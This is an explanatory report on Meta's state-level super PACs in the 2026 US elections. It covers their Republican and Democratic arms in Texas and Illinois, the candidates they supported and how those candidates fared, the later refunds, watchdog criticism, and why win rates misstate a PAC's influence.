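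Public First supports tighter regulation of AI than Leading the Future does, but it too has an arm for each party. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, leads its Democratic arm, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, leads its Republican arm. In July 2026, its affiliated nonprofit also announced a $15 million project to win Republicans and conservatives over to AI safeguards, according to *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). Groups on opposite sides of the AI debate use this structure to influence both parties, so it reveals little about what a network wants.

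Meta's version has a single corporate donor, while the others collect from several companies or individuals. It also works in state elections, where disclosure is slower and more scattered. Another AI super PAC may soon join it there. Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Build American AI, the nonprofit affiliated with Leading the Future, announced its own Section 527 super PAC, Building the Future. The nonprofit said its wider campaign for data centers would expand as legislatures drafted bills for 2027.

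### The objection that it hides one interest

Watchdog groups object that giving to both parties can serve one industry while looking like ordinary support for each. Campaign Legal Center argues in *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) that AI companies and investors fund willing candidates "regardless of political affiliation" to drown out other voices, including ordinary voters. The report's main examples are OpenAI, Anthropic and their backers, but the argument also applies to Meta. If a company has allies in both parties' primaries, a voter who wants stricter rules for AI can't get them simply by switching parties.

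The charge of hiding is partly wrong, because Meta's funding is public. Illinois lists Meta as the Democratic arm's only contributor, and Palecek's campaign found out soon enough to use it against her opponent. Meta also names all four of its committees on its website. But voters are unlikely to see the connection between them. A leaflet from Making Our Tomorrow gives a Chicago Democrat no reason to suspect that Meta is also paying for Republican campaigns in Texas.

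The committees' names make this worse because they are uninformative, and a voter could easily confuse Forge the Future with Leading the Future or Building the Future. In an article on Techdirt's *superpacs* page, legal scholars Brian Sheppard and Andrew Moshirnia found that some strategists choose PAC names that suggest the opposite of their real aims, and that this misleads voters. Meta's names are not deceptive in that way.

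Meta has not published a direct reply to this objection, but its political engagement page partly addresses it. Meta says there that executives' personal politics do not influence its contributions, that giving to a candidate does not imply agreement with everything the candidate believes, and that it expects nothing in return for its campaign contributions. But Tiffany Muller, the president of End Citizens United, which campaigns against big money in politics, told The Texas Tribune that AI super PACs in general spend because "they are expecting a return on that investment".

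Meta and the watchdogs could both be right. Meta denies making a bargain with a candidate, and there is no evidence of one here. But a company that helps elect people who already agree with it can benefit from their votes without a bargain. The denial therefore doesn't answer the watchdogs' complaint that voters may not realize whose priorities they are being asked to support. Meta could address much of that complaint by putting its name on the other committees, as it did in California.

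## What the PAC did in the 2026 elections

Meta's two party arms supported both Republicans and Democrats in early 2026, but never in the same state. By March 31 they had reported spending a combined $2.05 million, nearly all of it on twelve Republicans in Texas and four Democrats in Illinois.

### Texas

Texas held its primaries on March 3. Forge the Future Project spent about $1.23 million in support of its twelve candidates, according to the rounded amounts that Texas Scorecard took from state filings:

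| Candidate | Running for | Already in that office? | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly Hancock | Comptroller | Acting comptroller | $495,000 |
| Trent Ashby | State Senate | No | $194,000 |
| David Cook | State Senate | No | $174,000 |
| Brett Ligon | State Senate | No | $152,000 |
| Cole Hefner | State House | Yes | $38,000 |
| Cody Harris | State House | Yes | $38,000 |
| Morgan Meyer | State House | Yes | $29,000 |
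| Helen Kerwin | State House | Yes | $27,000 to $30,000 |
| Pat Curry | State House | Yes | $27,000 to $30,000 |
| Caroline Harris Davila | State House | Yes | $23,000 |
| Lacey Hull | State House | Yes | $21,000 |
| Janie Lopez | State House | Yes | $9,000 |

Hancock lost. Lee (2026) reported in April, in *Tech cash flows to Texas lawmakers debating data centers*, that ten of the other eleven had won their Republican nominations and that one, whom Lee does not name, faced a special election in May. So none of the twelve was in the party runoffs on May 26. AI-backed candidates won four Texas runoffs that day, but they were running for Congress with money from Leading the Future and Public First.

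Meta spent the most on the race for Texas comptroller, the state's chief financial officer. The comptroller has no vote on AI bills, but the office certifies which data centers qualify for a state sales tax exemption, and Meta builds data centers in Texas. The race was also statewide, so reaching its voters cost more. Meta has not explained the choice.

The three Senate candidates, all seeking open seats, received about $520,000 in total. The eight House incumbents received about $215,000, or $27,000 each on average. Sums that small look more like gestures of goodwill toward sitting legislators than attempts to decide their races.

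Meta said it wanted candidates who embrace AI development, and these legislators had at least one chance to vote on AI. In 2025 Texas passed a law that prohibits certain uses of AI, including discrimination and the encouragement of self-harm. All eight House incumbents were in the House at the time, as were Ashby and Cook. Neither Texas Scorecard nor Lee reports how they voted or identifies any of them as having written a bill on AI or data centers.

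### Illinois

Two weeks later, on March 17, Making Our Tomorrow did much worse in Illinois. Its four candidates were all running in Democratic primaries for the state House. (Common Dreams wrongly described Meta's races in both Illinois and Texas as congressional.) Rallies' *Meta Pours $750K into Illinois Primaries Ahead of Social Media Tax Vote* gives the amounts for each candidate when the committee had spent $340,000, about half of its eventual total:

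| District | Candidate | Position | Early spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12th | Paul Kendrick | Open seat | $142,000 | Won |
| 13th | Adam Braun | Open seat | $106,000 | Lost |
| 34th | Aja Kearney | Not an incumbent | $49,000 | Lost |
| 40th | Jaime Andrade | Incumbent | $43,000 | Lost |

IPM Newsroom's *Super PAC scorecard* called this "a dismal showing" and put the cost at about $750,000. Meta gave the committee that amount for Illinois, but the committee probably spent a little less. State records list $561,032 in payments through March 9. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), an anonymous tracker built on public filings, logged three later batches worth about $173,000, some of which may overlap with the earlier payments. The committee's tax report lists $694,332 in total spending for the quarter, so if the report is complete, the Illinois campaign cost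 no more than that.

Meta had immediate reasons to care about the Illinois House, where legislators were about to consider a tax on social media platforms, a two-year moratorium on tax incentives for data centers, and limits on algorithms that interact with minors. Yet Rallies reports that several of the candidates Meta helped had publicly supported stricter rules for social media and data centers. Rallies is an automated summary of a news report and does not name these candidates, so the claim needs confirming. If it is right, Meta may have judged that their opponents would be worse, or that legislators it had helped would be more willing to listen to it.

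### The split between the parties

The PAC's two arms spent about $1.23 million supporting named Republican candidates and at most $694,332 supporting named Democrats. Nearly two thirds of the money went to support Republicans, even though the two arms had equal funding. Spending for Hancock in the comptroller's race accounts for almost all of the gap. Without it, the Republican total falls to about $735,000, close to what Making Our Tomorrow spent in Illinois. Neither Texas Scorecard nor IPM Newsroom lists any spending against a candidate.

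Including California could put Democrats ahead. Anastasakos reported that Meta's separate committee there spent about $1.2 million supporting Xavier Becerra, the Democratic nominee for governor. With that included, Democrats would have received about $1.9 million and Republicans about $1.2 million. This isn't a full count of Meta's California spending, but it makes it hard to defend a claim that Meta favored Republicans in state elections.

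All these totals may be well short of what Meta spent. As of July 21, ProPublica's page for Forge the Future listed no report after March 31. Its page for Making Our Tomorrow, as stored in late April, ended at the same date. The Texas records that Lee and Texas Scorecard used stop at the end of February, a few days before the primary, but Forge the Future reported only $1.36 million in spending to the IRS for the whole quarter, so those records can be missing only about $130,000 from that period.

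The gap after March could be much larger. In August, *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026) reported an estimate by the Tech Oversight Project, a watchdog group critical of the industry, that more than $20 million in AI money had gone into state races, mostly from Meta and Google. The anonymous tracker had found only $1.9 million from Meta by June 22. California probably explains part of the difference, since Meta and Google jointly created a $10 million super PAC for legislative races there. But Jenkins also lists Alabama, Florida, Georgia, Ohio and South Dakota among the main states receiving the money, without breaking it down by company. Meta may have supported candidates in some of them. The arms' IRS reports from April onward and the five states' own records would show whether it did, and Meta's twice-yearly report on corporate contributions might too.

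ATEP's own payments are also only partly clear. ProPublica's California page lists two $2 million payments by the committee on February 17, the day before Making Our Tomorrow began spending in Illinois. If one went to each party arm and Meta added $750,000 to each directly, the totals would match the $2.75 million that each arm reported. But the Texas filing lists Meta itself as giving $1.365 million to Forge the Future in February, which doesn't fit this explanation neatly. ProPublica also lists about $6 million in contributions from ATEP to other Section 527 groups, so the known list may be missing at least one recipient.

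### The advertisements

Forge the Future began with digital ads for Hancock, Ashby and Ligon in February. Hancock's ad praised his efforts to keep taxes low and improve education and did not mention AI or data centers, according to a *Houston Chronicle* report excerpted in The Weaker Party's *Meta launches Texas campaign to get AI-friendly Republicans elected in March primary* (2026). The committee also paid for mail and phone calls, and nearly all of its money went through FP1 Strategies, a consulting firm in Virginia.

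In Illinois the committee bought digital ads, mailings and other voter contact. It is harder to establish how the committee described the candidates in them, and an ad for Hancock is poor evidence of how Meta addressed Chicago Democrats.

Avoiding the subject was common across the industry. The Tech Oversight Project had collected more than 175 ads for federal and state candidates by August, and its researchers told Jenkins that most did not discuss AI. Its collection, *AI Super PACs* (2026), is incomplete because the group can't capture every digital ad. But an Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2026) similarly said that AI and cryptocurrency groups only occasionally alluded to their industries in the Illinois congressional primaries.

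The ads did not raise AI because few primary voters choose a comptroller on that issue, and a consultant who wants to win will talk about taxes. A victory for one of these candidates would therefore not show that voters agreed with Meta about AI.

### The refunds

ATEP refunded $22 million of its original $45 million in July and August 2026 and gave $6 million to other groups. That left at most about $17 million for everything else, and it isn't clear how much of this ATEP had spent by the election. The California committee refunded another $3 million, so Meta's total commitment fell from $65 million to $40 million.

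Anastasakos reported that Meta's only explanation for the refunds was that they were "adjustments". News of the refunds came out in mid-October, just after political groups' third-quarter reports to the IRS were due.

Public anger over data centers is one possible explanation. By the end of August, Axios was calling the backlash a defining issue of the midterms. Other AI donors became more cautious too. Greg Brockman reportedly canceled a planned $25 million gift to Leading the Future, and Sledge found that the two federal AI networks had put only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general election races. Rick Claypool of the watchdog group Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout".

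A company in that position might fear that its support would hurt a candidate, a risk Braun faced when his opponent attacked him over Meta's money. But the backlash did not stop Build American AI, which had about $50 million in cash that August and was starting its data center campaign in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin.

The accounts suggest a more mundane explanation, that Meta had put in far more than it could use. By the end of March its two arms had spent less than half of their money, and ATEP still held most of its original contribution. State primaries are cheap, and most states had held theirs by late August. If Meta mainly wanted to influence primaries in safe districts, it had few left to enter. "Adjustments" would be a fair description of that, but it could also be a euphemism for a retreat.

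Poor results may have contributed to Meta's decision to take money back. The Texas candidate it spent the most on lost, as did three of the four candidates it backed in Illinois. But Meta knew these results in March and didn't take any money back until July.

Meta may also have been preparing for Democratic gains. Hoffman (2026), in *Meta shifts policy chief ahead of US midterm elections*, reported that Joel Kaplan, Meta's Republican policy chief, announced in October that he was leaving, just before an expected Democratic wave. Kaplan had gone with Baker to meet Trump's incoming chief of staff in 2024. But the announcement came two months after the last refund, and no public evidence connects it to the refunds.

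Overfunding best explains the figures, though the backlash could explain why Meta took the money back instead of saving it for 2027.

### November

Eleven of the candidates Meta helped in the spring, ten in Texas and Kendrick in Illinois, were due to appear on the November ballot as their parties' nominees. Kendrick's Chicago district is heavily Democratic, so the primary was his main obstacle. The best-known counts of how AI money fared in November cover only congressional races, so they can't be used to judge how Meta's committees did.

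The congressional results were bad for the AI industry. Democrats won control of Congress, and opposition to data centers helped shape key races, according to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026). AI super PACs had spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The largest bet was $4.8 million from groups linked to Leading the Future for Darline Graham, the losing Republican Senate candidate, whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline". On the same day, voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Those votes are good evidence that public anger about data centers was real, but they came too late to show what Meta was thinking in July.

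Anastasakos's account of the refunds does not mention Baker or Hilltop, and it is unclear whether they still run ATEP or had any say in returning the money.

### Why a win rate does not measure the PAC's effect

Meta's candidates won eleven of the fifteen primaries decided by early April, or 73 percent. The record is weaker when measured in dollars. Hancock alone accounted for 40 percent of the Texas money, and if the early split of the Illinois money held, about half the money in the two states went to losing candidates.

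Neither figure measures how much the PAC's spending changed the results. A PAC that supports ten incumbents who are certain to win will have a perfect record without affecting any race. If another PAC supports ten candidates who each have a 30 percent chance, and its ads raise that to 40 percent, an average of four will win, one more than would have won without the ads.

Backing safe candidates can greatly raise a super PAC's win rate. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, claimed to have backed the winner in 86 of 93 congressional races in 2026. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake had won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million had supported losers. Meta's super PAC may also have raised its win rate by backing eight House incumbents in Texas.

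Other groups' spending makes it even harder to credit or blame Meta for the results. Morgan Meyer, one of those incumbents, also had help from Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group. The group's *AFP-Texas Celebrates State House Primary Victories of Endorsed Candidates* describes how its volunteers knocked on doors and made calls. In Illinois, a super PAC funded by the sports betting companies DraftKings and FanDuel supported Andrade, Kearney and Braun. All three lost despite support from two industries, while Kendrick won without the betting money. With only four races, that could easily be chance.

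Estimating the PAC's effect would require knowing how each candidate would have done without its spending. Polls taken before and after the ads would help. So would a comparison with similar districts where the PAC didn't spend, though a PAC usually picks its districts for reasons that also affect the result.

A win rate also doesn't measure any influence a PAC has on legislators who fear becoming its target. White argues that much of the crypto PACs' leverage in Congress came from this fear, and that the losses in 2026 weakened it.
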